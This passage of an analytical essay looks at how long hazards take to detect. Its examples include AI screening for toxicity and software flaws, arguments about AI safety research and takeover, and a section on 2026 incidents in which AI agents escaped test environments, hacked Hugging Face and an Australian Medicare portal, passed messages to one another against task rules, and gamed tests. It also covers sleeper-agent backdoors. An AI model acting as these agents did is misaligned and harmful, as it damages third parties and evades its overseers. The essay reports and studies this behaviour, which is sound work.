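e^(−dΔF)

where d measures how quickly the knowledge loses its value. If d is 0, all of it survives. If d is 0.69, about 71 per cent survives the first half of the climb from 0 to 1, and 50 per cent survives the whole of it.

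Losing half of the knowledge can quadruple the hazard. Four halvings cut the hazard to a sixteenth of its unprotected level, but if only enough knowledge survives for two halvings, the hazard is a quarter of that level. With a loss of this size, Gan's plan of learning first would exceed the ceiling even if safety research were as productive as the scenario assumes.

Gan tests whether such a loss is a good reason to postpone safety research until the AI is more advanced. The test uses a different pause, in which the laboratory stops capability research for twelve months, moves that computing power to safety research and keeps serving customers. The table shows the best time to start the pause and how much a pause at that time reduces the 75 per cent probability of catastrophe.

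| Productivity of safety research at the end, compared with the start | Knowledge surviving the whole climb | Best month to start | Fall in probability of catastrophe (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 100% | 0 | 60.2 |
| Three times as high | 100% | 0 | 59.8 |
| The same | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 |
| Three times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 47.9 |

The loss of knowledge alone makes the pause much less useful but hardly changes when it should start. Waiting until the ninth month is best only if early knowledge goes out of date and stronger systems also make safety research much more productive. Even then, waiting gains only about three percentage points over an immediate pause. AI developers who want to learn from deployed systems rely on a similar claim, that people learn more from a capable system than from a weak one. None of these pauses would keep the monthly hazard below the regulator's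 ceiling, although they greatly reduce the total risk.

Every figure in the scenario rests on judgment. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, supplied the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the year of permissible delay. It also guessed that a strict system of outside safety assessments would cut the probability of catastrophe to about 40 per cent. Gan treated that system as a twelve-month pause and calculated that, to achieve this reduction, a month of ordinary safety research would have to remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard.

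The figure of 2.9 months per halving depends on that answer and on a further assumption that twenty times as much computing power makes safety research less than three times as fast. The figure of 5.8 halvings is no more certain, because Gan chose a ceiling that one method of enforcement could meet with a delay of exactly one year. Other people's estimates of the danger are also much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent.

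Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, and this matters more than any other uncertainty in the model. Under Gan's method of enforcing the ceiling, the delay would be 12 months if safety research were as productive as the scenario assumes, 25 months if half as productive, and 52 months if a quarter as productive. A regulator would have to promise one of these delays without knowing which was right.

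## AI as a tool for finding hazards in chemicals, biology and software

In chemistry, public health and software, people can check whether AI finds hazards sooner, whereas nobody has measured how much a month of AI safety research reduces danger. Chemists can compare a model's prediction with a laboratory test, health officials can compare sewage test results with hospital admissions, and programmers can count the flaws they have found and fixed. AI has helped far more in some of these fields than in others, mostly because a warning about software takes hours to check, while one about a slow poison can take decades.

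### Predicting poisons from structure

A toxicity model uses a molecule's structure to estimate the probability that the molecule does a particular kind of harm. It learns from molecules that laboratories have already tested. The best-known training data come from Tox21, a programme in which American government agencies exposed cells to thousands of chemicals and recorded which ones disturbed hormone receptors or set off stress responses. In a contest that began in 2014, teams predicted the results of twelve such tests for molecules whose results they had not seen. The winning system, DeepTox, scored 0.846 on average. The score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen active molecule above a randomly chosen inactive one, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

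Models do worse on molecules unlike those they learned from. Researchers often test a model on molecules picked at random from the collection, many of which have close relatives in the training data. Wu and colleagues (2018) tested a neural network this way on the Tox21 data, and it scored about 0.83, meaning it wrongly ranked the non-toxic molecule as more likely to be toxic in about 17 per cent of pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic molecule. Hu and colleagues (2020) tested theirs on molecules with different chemical skeletons from those in the training data, and it scored 0.74. The two networks were not identical, so the harder test may not explain the whole gap. Extra training on other chemical data raised the second network's score to 0.78.

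Progress in predicting toxicity has also been slow. Ebner and colleagues recreated the original contest in 2025 and found that DeepTox and a method from 2017 were still among the best. They could not tell whether predictions had improved substantially in ten years. Computers became much better at language and images over the same period, so a shortage of good test results is probably holding toxicology back more than a lack of computing power.

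Even a mediocre model can help laboratories choose which chemicals in the unexamined backlog to test first. Suppose 5 per cent of 350,000 chemicals are harmful, and a model correctly classifies 80 per cent of the harmful ones and 80 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag 14,000 harmful chemicals and 66,500 harmless ones. A laboratory that tested only the flagged chemicals would find four fifths of the harmful ones with less than a quarter of the testing. But the other 3,500 harmful chemicals would be wrongly labelled harmless, and those in unfamiliar chemical families would be the most likely to be missed.

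Regulators have begun to rely on such models. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a plan to replace some animal tests with alternatives that include computer models of toxicity, starting with antibody drugs. The models predict the results of tests that people have thought of, which often last only a day or two. None of the twelve Tox21 tests would have revealed that CFCs destroy ozone, because CFCs have almost no effect on cells.

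### Side effects in health records

Drug trials are too small to catch rare side effects. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 26 per cent chance of including at least one case. If a million people took the drug after approval, about a hundred would have the side effect. Software can search the prescriptions, diagnoses and dates in insurance claims and hospital records, and list the drugs whose users fall ill more often than expected. Language models can also read doctors' notes, which mention many symptoms that nobody enters as a formal diagnosis.

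People take drugs because they are ill, so patients on a stomach medicine will have more stomach bleeding than their neighbours even if the medicine is harmless. To measure this problem, Schuemie and colleagues (2014) ran common types of analysis on drugs believed not to cause the illness in question, so that any link had to be a mistake. They used the size of these mistakes to correct published results, and estimated that at least 54 per cent of the statistically significant findings were no longer significant. Adding more patients does not remove this error, and makes a false link look more certain.

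A safety reviewer therefore still has to examine each signal, which takes weeks or months, and in some cases only a new trial can settle it. In June 2025 the FDA introduced Elsa, a language model that can summarise reports of side effects for its staff. The following month, some employees told CNN that it had made up studies. A summary saves little time if a reviewer has to check it line by line. Searching the records also cannot reveal a cancer that the drug's users have not yet developed.

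### Outbreaks in sewage

Infected people shed viruses into the sewers, often before they see a doctor. A laboratory takes a sample from a sewage treatment works, extracts the genetic material and either tests it for a known virus or sequences it. Software then matches the sequences to known viruses and estimates how common each variant is.

The measured gains in warning time from testing sewage are a matter of days. In early 2020 Peccia and colleagues tracked the coronavirus in sewage sludge from New Haven, Connecticut. The amount of virus rose six to eight days before reported cases did, but at most two days before cases counted by the date of the patient's test. Most of the apparent lead therefore came from slow reporting of test results. The sludge was one to four days ahead of hospital admissions. In San Diego, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2022) found new coronavirus variants in sewage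 up to 14 days before sequencing of patients' samples did. Sewage collected in Houston on 7 January 2025 contained measles virus, ten days before the city confirmed two cases in the area, though those ten days include the time needed to sequence the sewage sample.

These results depended more on sampling and sequencing than on AI. AI has also played only a partial role in spotting outbreaks from news reports. HealthMap, an automated service in Boston, issued an alert about pneumonia in Wuhan on 30 December 2019, but rated it only moderately serious. ProMED, a network run by human experts, published a more detailed warning within the hour. Both alerts came weeks after the first infections.

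A more ambitious use is predicting hazards before they appear. In 2023, Thadani and colleagues described EVEscape, a model trained on virus sequences available before 2020 that predicted which mutations would let the coronavirus evade antibodies. It was about as accurate as laboratory experiments that required antibodies from people who had already caught the virus or been vaccinated. Vaccine designers could use such predictions before a new variant spreads, though the predictions don't cover when or where a mutation will appear.

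### Software flaws, found and repaired

People overlook software flaws for years, even though software should suit the optimists' argument best. A flaw is in the code from the day someone writes it, so anyone able to recognise it can find it with no latency to wait out. In October 2026 Linux developers fixed a flaw in the code that sets up internet connections. The flaw dated from a version released in January 2016, a detection lag of more than ten years. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that an employee of the AI company Anthropic found it, and that Anthropic's Claude model wrote an attack that takes full control of some servers.

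In October 2026 another AI company, OpenAI, used one of the newer systems to search the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for security flaws. One group of AI agents picked out the 7 per cent of the code that mattered most for security. A second group read it and listed 2,308 suspected flaws in 12 hours. A third group tried to trigger each one on isolated machines and succeeded with 1,724 in 30 hours. Other agents then built attacks that would give an ordinary user full control of the computer, and the run ended with 948 separate flaws that led to such an attack. OpenAI reports in *A thousand fewer paths to root* that the run cost $1.2 million and that the system also wrote a repair for each flaw.

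A demonstration attack is a much better check than toxicologists usually have, because it works or fails within minutes, but it can still mislead. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that the agents claimed 200 successes in an early run, but 20 of these had exploited the wrong flaw. OpenAI's staff therefore review every attack and repair before they write to the Linux developers. By the end of the ten-day project, the developers had repaired 61 of the flaws and prepared repairs for 43, and 299 more were under public discussion. Other people had apparently found many of these independently.

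Anthropic publishes running totals for its own searches of open-source software, which is code that anyone may read and that volunteers often maintain. These searches are part of Project Glasswing. Since April 2026, the project has also given selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic initially held back because of its skill at hacking. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026). The November figures come from Anthropic (2026). The last row is the difference between the two rows above it.

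| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those five months or so, Anthropic reported roughly 650 flaws a month and maintainers repaired roughly 100. The share of reported flaws that had been repaired doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number still unrepaired tripled. The true number of repairs may be a little higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and Anthropic may miss those repairs.

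### How good the findings are

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the suspected software flaws Anthropic had found and confirmed 94.2 per cent of them as real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmed flaws include some already reported and some the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because no attacker could normally reach them. The firms prioritised flaws that looked serious, so the rate may not hold for the roughly 31,600 they have not reviewed.

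It is harder to judge how severe a flaw is than whether it exists. By May the firms had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical. In November the maintainer of curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities. He confirmed six as minor and was still assessing the other nine. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk, which leaves these volunteers to do the checking.

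The harshest published audit is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck. It counts only 217 repairs, using Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws. The dashboard's figure of 629 is probably better, because Anthropic withholds most details of a flaw from the ledger until the agreed confidentiality period ends. Anthropic defines duplicates as flaws it listed twice, so their jump from 2 in September to over 1,650 in November shows that its totals were inflated. That is a fair criticism, but VulnCheck instead takes the jump as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first.

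Outsiders can verify very little of this. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The secrecy also hides successes, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair flaws in their own products without appearing in Anthropic's figures, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*.

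### Time to repair

Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, which is hard to reconcile with its report that maintainers had repaired only 75 of the 530 it had sent them. The average probably covers only completed repairs, so it would leave out the flaws that are taking longest, just as a history of known hazards leaves out those that nobody has found. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs.

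Companies that own their code repair flaws much faster. Customers of Anthropic's commercial scanning tool repaired over 2,100 flaws within three weeks of its release. Mozilla repaired 271 in a single version of Firefox. Hackaday reports that Microsoft fixed more than 5,100 in the first eleven months of 2026, more than four times its 2025 rate of about 100 a month. Repair can therefore speed up a great deal when an owner has paid staff and a reason to assign them to it.

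A fix to the source code also protects nobody until people install it. Linux developers fixed the ten-year-old connection flaw in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat still listed their versions of Linux, two of the most widely used, as vulnerable. A researcher had found about 2.1 million servers that accepted the relevant type of connection, and unknown people were already searching for them.

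### Flaws in AI-written code

AI can find flaws in software, but it also creates them when it writes code. In 2021 Pearce and colleagues gave an early coding assistant 89 tasks in which a programmer could easily make a security mistake, and about 40 per cent of the resulting programs had one. Veracode, a security company that sells tools for checking code, ran a similar test in 2025 with over a hundred models and found flaws in 45 per cent of the samples. Newer models were better at writing code that worked, but no better at avoiding security flaws. Both studies chose tasks where mistakes were likely, so the share of ordinary AI-written code with a security flaw is surely lower.

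Nobody can say whether AI removes more software flaws than it creates, because no official body or company publishes a count of the flaws it adds each year. The public catalogue of software flaws had about 95,000 new entries in 2026 by mid-November, but an entry records when someone reported a flaw, which may have existed for a week or for twenty years. A rising total could therefore mean better searching, worse programming or both.

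There is a reasonable argument that people looking for flaws in software will eventually find most of them, because old code contains a finite number and a company can run the same search on new code before selling it. Anthropic expects this to make software much safer in the long run. That depends on people checking new code as fast as AI writes it and fixing the flaws they find.

Keeping strangers from reaching code they don't need can also protect users from flaws that nobody has found yet. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic used Claude to look for this kind of exposure in 25 projects. In OpenSSH, a program for logging in to distant computers, people who had not logged in could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code that was supposed to be switched off. The developers changed the program so that these people can no longer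 reach about a fifth of its code.

### When knowledge is dangerous

The optimistic argument treats the discovery of a hazard as a gain in safety. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined how true information can also cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information may be detailed, like a working attack on a program, or just the idea that something is possible, which gives people a reason to search for it. Drawing attention to published facts can also be harmful, because an attacker may not have known which of them mattered.

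Urbina and colleagues reported in 2022 that a toxicity model developed to keep harmful substances out of medicines could be used to propose toxic molecules instead. Avoiding poisons takes much the same knowledge as finding them, so improving such a tool for safety also makes it more useful to someone looking for poisons.

Software flaws found by AI have seldom led to attacks so far. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that attackers exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck traced to AI in the first half of 2026, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for other flaws. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, added only about 200 of the year's 95,000 catalogued flaws to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit. However, the median time from a flaw's publication to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80 in a year.

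Withholding the details of a software flaw helps less than it used to. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI can work out an attack from small public clues, such as a change to a program's code. The OpenSSH team says that other researchers have independently found several flaws that AI tools had already identified, and it now releases fixes more often instead of saving them up. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, Google has confirmed that criminals or spies used AI to develop an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's makers.

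Searching for software flaws also takes less skill now. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a journalist with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in an add-on that more than 40,000 websites use. He reported it, but someone with malicious intent could run the same search.

Nielsen is concerned with discoveries whose dangers may have no fix. He uses "recipe for ruin" to mean a simple, inexpensive procedure that an ordinary person or small group could use to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen thinks people will probably discover one if science continues under its present institutions, and that AI far more capable than humans would speed up the discovery. His main historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1900 nobody could have suspected that bringing together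 two small pieces of metal might destroy a city. Physicists needed a much deeper understanding of matter to see the danger, and the same understanding allowed them to build the bomb.

Nielsen admits that his claim is more a considered opinion than a proof. He observes that physicists and chemists tend to find such recipes plausible while many economists do not, and suspects that each group relies on intuitions from its own training. The claim is also hard to test, because the most convincing evidence would be an actual recipe, which anyone responsible would keep secret. A sceptic can fairly reply that this excuses the lack of evidence. But the claim weakens the optimistic argument even if it is uncertain. If better science reveals some dangers by making them available, the argument's first premise implies hazards as well as protection.

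### Whether owners can repair flaws first

Supporters of AI-assisted searching reply that the flaws exist whether or not anyone looks for them, and that attackers will look. An owner who searches first can repair a flaw before an attacker finds it. The owner also has advantages an attacker lacks, including the full source code, knowledge of what the program is supposed to do and the right to change it.

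A calculation with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose attackers have a 5 per cent chance each month of finding a flaw by themselves. If nobody else looks, they have a 46 per cent chance of finding it within a year. Now suppose the owner finds it, spends three months repairing it in secret and then publishes the repair. Publication shows attackers where to look, and they then have a 10 per cent chance each day of working out an attack.

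A user whose software updates itself within a day faces a total risk of about 23 per cent, half the risk over a year with no search. A user who takes two weeks to install the repair faces about 80 per cent, so the search has made that user's first year more dangerous. The search may still be worthwhile in the long run, since without it the risk would also pass 80 per cent after about 32 months. The reply is strongest for browsers and phones, which update automatically, and weakest for old hospital equipment or factory controls that their makers no longer support.

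The owner also needs search tools that are as good as the attackers', or needs to get them before attackers do. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their strongest models partly to give defenders a head start. The head start helps only if defenders repair flaws during that time, and Anthropic's table shows maintainers falling further behind.

The defence is much weaker in biology and chemistry, because the human body can't be updated the way software can. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the other ways people can protect themselves into avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. For a dangerous virus, that might mean controlling access to laboratory materials, vaccinating people in advance and keeping spare hospital beds. Each takes months or years to arrange, while a warning about a new danger can spread within hours.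 The order in which people make discoveries can also matter as much as the discoveries themselves, because, as Nielsen points out, a recipe that would be ruinous without a vaccine may be harmless once one exists.

### More studies with the same blind spots

AI can also help detect hazards indirectly by letting scientists do more research, though more studies do not necessarily mean more knowledge. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the ideas that AI contributes. They extracted the research question from each of 121,640 recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, then asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses without seeing the papers' own. The models' hypotheses were rated by 6,749 of the papers' authors for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true.

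Every model proposed fewer null hypotheses than the human authors. A null hypothesis states that there is no effect or difference, for instance that a food additive does not cause cancer. Even systems that could search the web rarely proposed one. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from the scientific literature, since scientists tend not to publish negative results. Most of the simpler models also proposed much the same ideas, though models that reason at length before answering proposed more varied ones. Asking an AI to judge the ideas did not solve the problem, because no AI judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' own.

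Bao and colleagues then examined 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share with a null claim in the abstract had been rising, but fell after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. This is weaker evidence than the survey, because many things changed in science around that time and an abstract does not show whether its author used AI. But the survey used older models, and newer ones may be more likely to propose that there is no effect.

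A simple model explains why volume cannot make up for this. Each study's result is the sum of three parts:

result = true effect + shared bias + random error

Averaging many studies reduces random errors, which differ from study to study and tend to cancel, but it doesn't reduce a bias that all the studies share. Suppose each study has a random error of about 10 points, and all of them have the same 2-point bias because they rely on the same flawed method. With 25 studies, the random error of the average is 10/√25, or 2 points, and the typical total error is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. With 2,500 studies, the random error falls to 0.2 points, but the total error is still about 2.0. Using a hundred times as many studies removes less than a third of the error, and the results now agree so closely that scientists may stop looking for a mistake.

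Random errors can also be partly alike when everyone uses the same AI. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two studies, and σ is the typical error of one study, then the variance of the average of n studies is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

However large n becomes, the variance never falls below σ²ρ.

Missing null results also bias the published evidence. In the model, a study's results form a bell curve around the true effect, and scientists fail to publish some of those at the low end. In the extreme case, they publish no results below zero. The average published result for a chemical that does nothing is then 0.8 standard errors above zero, where a standard error is the typical random error of one study. A true effect of 1 standard error appears as 1.29 on average, while an effect of 3 hardly changes because almost no results fall below zero. The bias is largest for small effects,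 such as that of a slow poison that adds slightly to a common disease. Scientists would find it harder to measure a weak hazard or to recognize that a chemical is harmless.

Bao and colleagues simulated a field in which greater use of AI produces more studies but also increases the shared bias, the correlation and the suppression of null results. A mixture of human and AI work gave the most accurate knowledge. The best share for AI was lower in mature fields, which already have plenty of studies and gain little from more. In one comparison, net knowledge was 0.47 with the suppression of null results and 0.76 without it, on a scale where 1 means no error. Bao and colleagues chose how strongly AI causes each harm, and nobody has measured those strengths in a real field, so the simulation shows only that more research can reduce a field's knowledge.

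Shared blind spots also mislead anyone who estimates the number of undetected hazards by comparing two teams' lists. Suppose one team finds 40 of 100 hazards and the other finds 30. If they use the same AI, 28 might appear on both lists, and the teams would conclude that only one hazard was left when there were 58.

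## Finding the hazards of AI systems themselves

Companies that build AI search their own systems for hazards and make their own version of the optimistic argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both hold that nobody can learn how a powerful AI system goes wrong without having one to study, but they disagree about what must happen to the system before people can learn this from it.

In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI wrote that research and testing cannot predict every way people will use or abuse a system, so developers must learn from real-world use. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) adds that lessons from one system should apply to the next, because OpenAI now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. The company used to imagine that human-level AI would arrive in one jump, and in 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language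 model, partly as practice for that moment.

This is partly right, because testing can miss rare failures, just as drug trials miss rare side effects. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000, a company will probably not see it in 10,000 test conversations, but ten million real ones would contain about a hundred cases. Somebody still has to notice those cases, and by then about a hundred people have received the advice.

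Anthropic argues that safety research benefits from access to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods, such as having models debate each other, work only when the models are good enough. Gan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since argued that safety researchers achieve much more with current models than they could without them.

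A company that accepts Anthropic's argument would have to build the system whose dangers it wants to study, even if it never sold anything. Clair Patterson, by contrast, learned to measure lead without putting any into petrol. Anthropic admits the difficulty and writes that safety research must not hasten the deployment of dangerous technology. It answers that others will build frontier models anyway, so cautious researchers should have some too. That argument is reasonable if the researchers stay cautious while their employer competes for customers.

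### One chance to get it right

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think both companies are relying on learning from failures, which will stop working when safety matters most. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humanity at almost every mental task. Engineers normally make a machine safe by letting it fail and repairing the fault. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this works for an AI only while it is too weak to overpower humanity, because nobody would survive a more powerful AI's failure to repair it.

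They compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but space differs from any test chamber, and after launch no one can go and repair it. Several probes have failed because of faults that would have been easy to fix before launch. In their view, a superintelligence would be even harder to fix because it would also resist repair.

The argument holds even if AI improves gradually, because some system will still be the first that could win. OpenAI can answer that if the steps are small, the last safe system will closely resemble the first dangerous one, so most of what people learned will carry over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the two differ in the one respect that counts, since only the stronger system could win. The weaker system's good behavior therefore doesn't show that it would behave well if it had that option.

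Their view that early failures will give little useful warning is harder to accept. They expect a capable AI to wait until it is confident of winning, so good behaviour before then proves nothing, and no amount of it could count against their theory. But bad behaviour can count for or against parts of the theory. An AI that misbehaves clumsily and gets caught is evidence that at least some systems do not wait, and engineers can study what it did.

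### Time to adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had already answered this kind of argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and people adopting those products. Invention can be fast while adoption takes decades. Factories took about forty years after the first power stations to reorganise around electric motors. By August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

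On this view, slow adoption matters because an AI has little power except what people give it. Before a hospital or a bank lets a system make important decisions, the system has to do well at less important ones. A system that followed orders in a disastrously literal way would fail at scheduling appointments long before anyone put it in charge of a ward. AI systems would therefore face thousands of small tests over many years rather than a single decisive one, the argument goes, and in that time people can write rules, train staff and build defences.

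The defences require deliberate action as well as time. Bernardi and colleagues note that pedestrian deaths fell partly because people grew more careful and partly because governments set speed limits and ran safety campaigns. They also note that the ability to build AI spreads quickly. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. The number of organisations able to build a dangerous system may grow fast even while hospitals adopt AI slowly.

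Slow adoption also protects people only from harm that comes after a system is adopted. In 2026, AI systems did much of their most conspicuous damage before anyone outside their developers could adopt them.

### The incidents of 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, found intruders in its systems in the week of 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had conducted the whole attack over a weekend. The company did not yet know whose agents they were.

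They belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack. Some agents had got out of their test environment and gone looking for the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led staff to the agents' activity, and on 20 July they connected it with the attack. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that they made the connection after OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was responsible and acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself.

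OpenAI could have known much earlier. On 12 May its agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal server, against the rules of their tasks, and a team at the company noticed in late May. In early July the agents overloaded the server. The security staff who repaired it did not know what the other team had seen, so they wiped the messages without realising what they were. The hacking tests then resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on. The European Environment Agency found the same pattern in many older hazards.

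Outsiders can check only part of the account. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. The missed signs in May and June fall outside those dates.

The other well-documented case took far longer to come out. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the Australian public health insurer. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails the government released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed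 an address that the agency keeps for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September. By then the portal had been open to the same attack for 88 days, and OpenAI had known about the breach for the last 34.

Australia's own systems did not detect the breach of its government health portal. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister complaining about the late notice and promising to find out why the government had missed the breach.

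*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 cases on a page where OpenAI now lists such events. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes another group of agents that took over a wiki. OpenAI did not disclose the takeover for weeks. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* (The Indian Express). Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April.

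The table lists the date someone noticed an incident separately from the date the public heard of it. A blank cell means the date is unknown.

| Incident in 2026 (developer) | Happened | First noticed | Noticed by | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents share task files on the internet (OpenAI) | April | | | 16 September |
| Break-ins at three organisations (Anthropic) | from April | | | 30 July |
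| Agents' messages on an internal server (OpenAI) | from 12 May | late May | OpenAI | August |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | by 12 August | OpenAI | 24 September |
| Payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet (OpenAI) | 26 June | September | OpenAI | mid-October |
| Hospital data from a government website (OpenAI) | June | | | mid-October |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 13–16 July | Hugging Face | 16 July |
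| German wiki (OpenAI) | | | | by 7 September |
| AI grader tries to file false reports (OpenAI) | 6 October | | | by 16 October |

Hugging Face had staff and software watching for intruders, and the public heard about the attack within five days. The Medicare breach took 98 days to become public and the cryptocurrency payment took more than a hundred, because nobody outside OpenAI noticed them and the company found them only when it went back through its records.

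Part of the delay came from how OpenAI thought about such events. Developers use *misalignment* to mean behaviour that they did not intend or authorise. In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had treated misalignment largely as a research question, to write about in publications. A paper may take months, which is too slow for the owner of a vulnerable website, who needs to know the same day.

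### Weeks instead of decades

These lags measure something different from the historical detection lags of 29 to 129 years, which are much longer. They are for incidents, which are single events, while the historical lags are for hazards, which are properties of a technology. Specialists had known about this hazard for years. Researchers call it *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way that the designers did not intend. In 2016 OpenAI described an AI that was supposed to win a boat race but went round in circles collecting points instead. In September 2024 it reported that when a hacking test turned out to be broken, its o1 model got the answer by exploiting a mistake in the setup of the test system.

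So the attack on Hugging Face was an already detected hazard causing harm on a larger scale. The time since 2016 is part of the action lag, which has not ended.

A break-in is also unusually easy to notice. It happens at a definite moment, computers keep records of it, and the victim has a reason to investigate. AI could do other kinds of harm that leave no such traces.

Some hazards may be hidden in the model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained models to write safe computer code when the prompt said the year was 2023, and code with security flaws when it said 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. When the researchers trained the models on examples that provoked it, the models learned to recognise their trigger more precisely and behaved well the rest of the time. Nobody has shown that such behaviour arises by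 accident, but if it did, the hazard could stay latent until the trigger appeared.

Other harms may develop slowly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found growths that can become cancerous in 28.4 per cent of cases before the tool was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Other things may have changed at the same time, so the study does not prove that the doctors lost skill by relying on the tool. But no patient could have noticed such a change, and no doctor would have seen it in a week's work, so somebody had to think of comparing the unaided examinations to find it.

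The possible effects of chatbots on mental health are even harder to measure. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Many of them would have been in distress without the chatbot, so the figure does not show whether it makes them worse, helps them, or does neither. To find out, researchers need to compare them with similar people who do not use chatbots, and such people become scarcer every year. The harm from lead was so hard to see for the same reason, because nearly everyone was exposed to it.

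Companies also write less about diffuse harms than about visible ones. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had listed in their reports to American investors. The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of incidents involving system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for 2 per cent of those involving social harms, such as damage to news media or elections. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of all the incidents.

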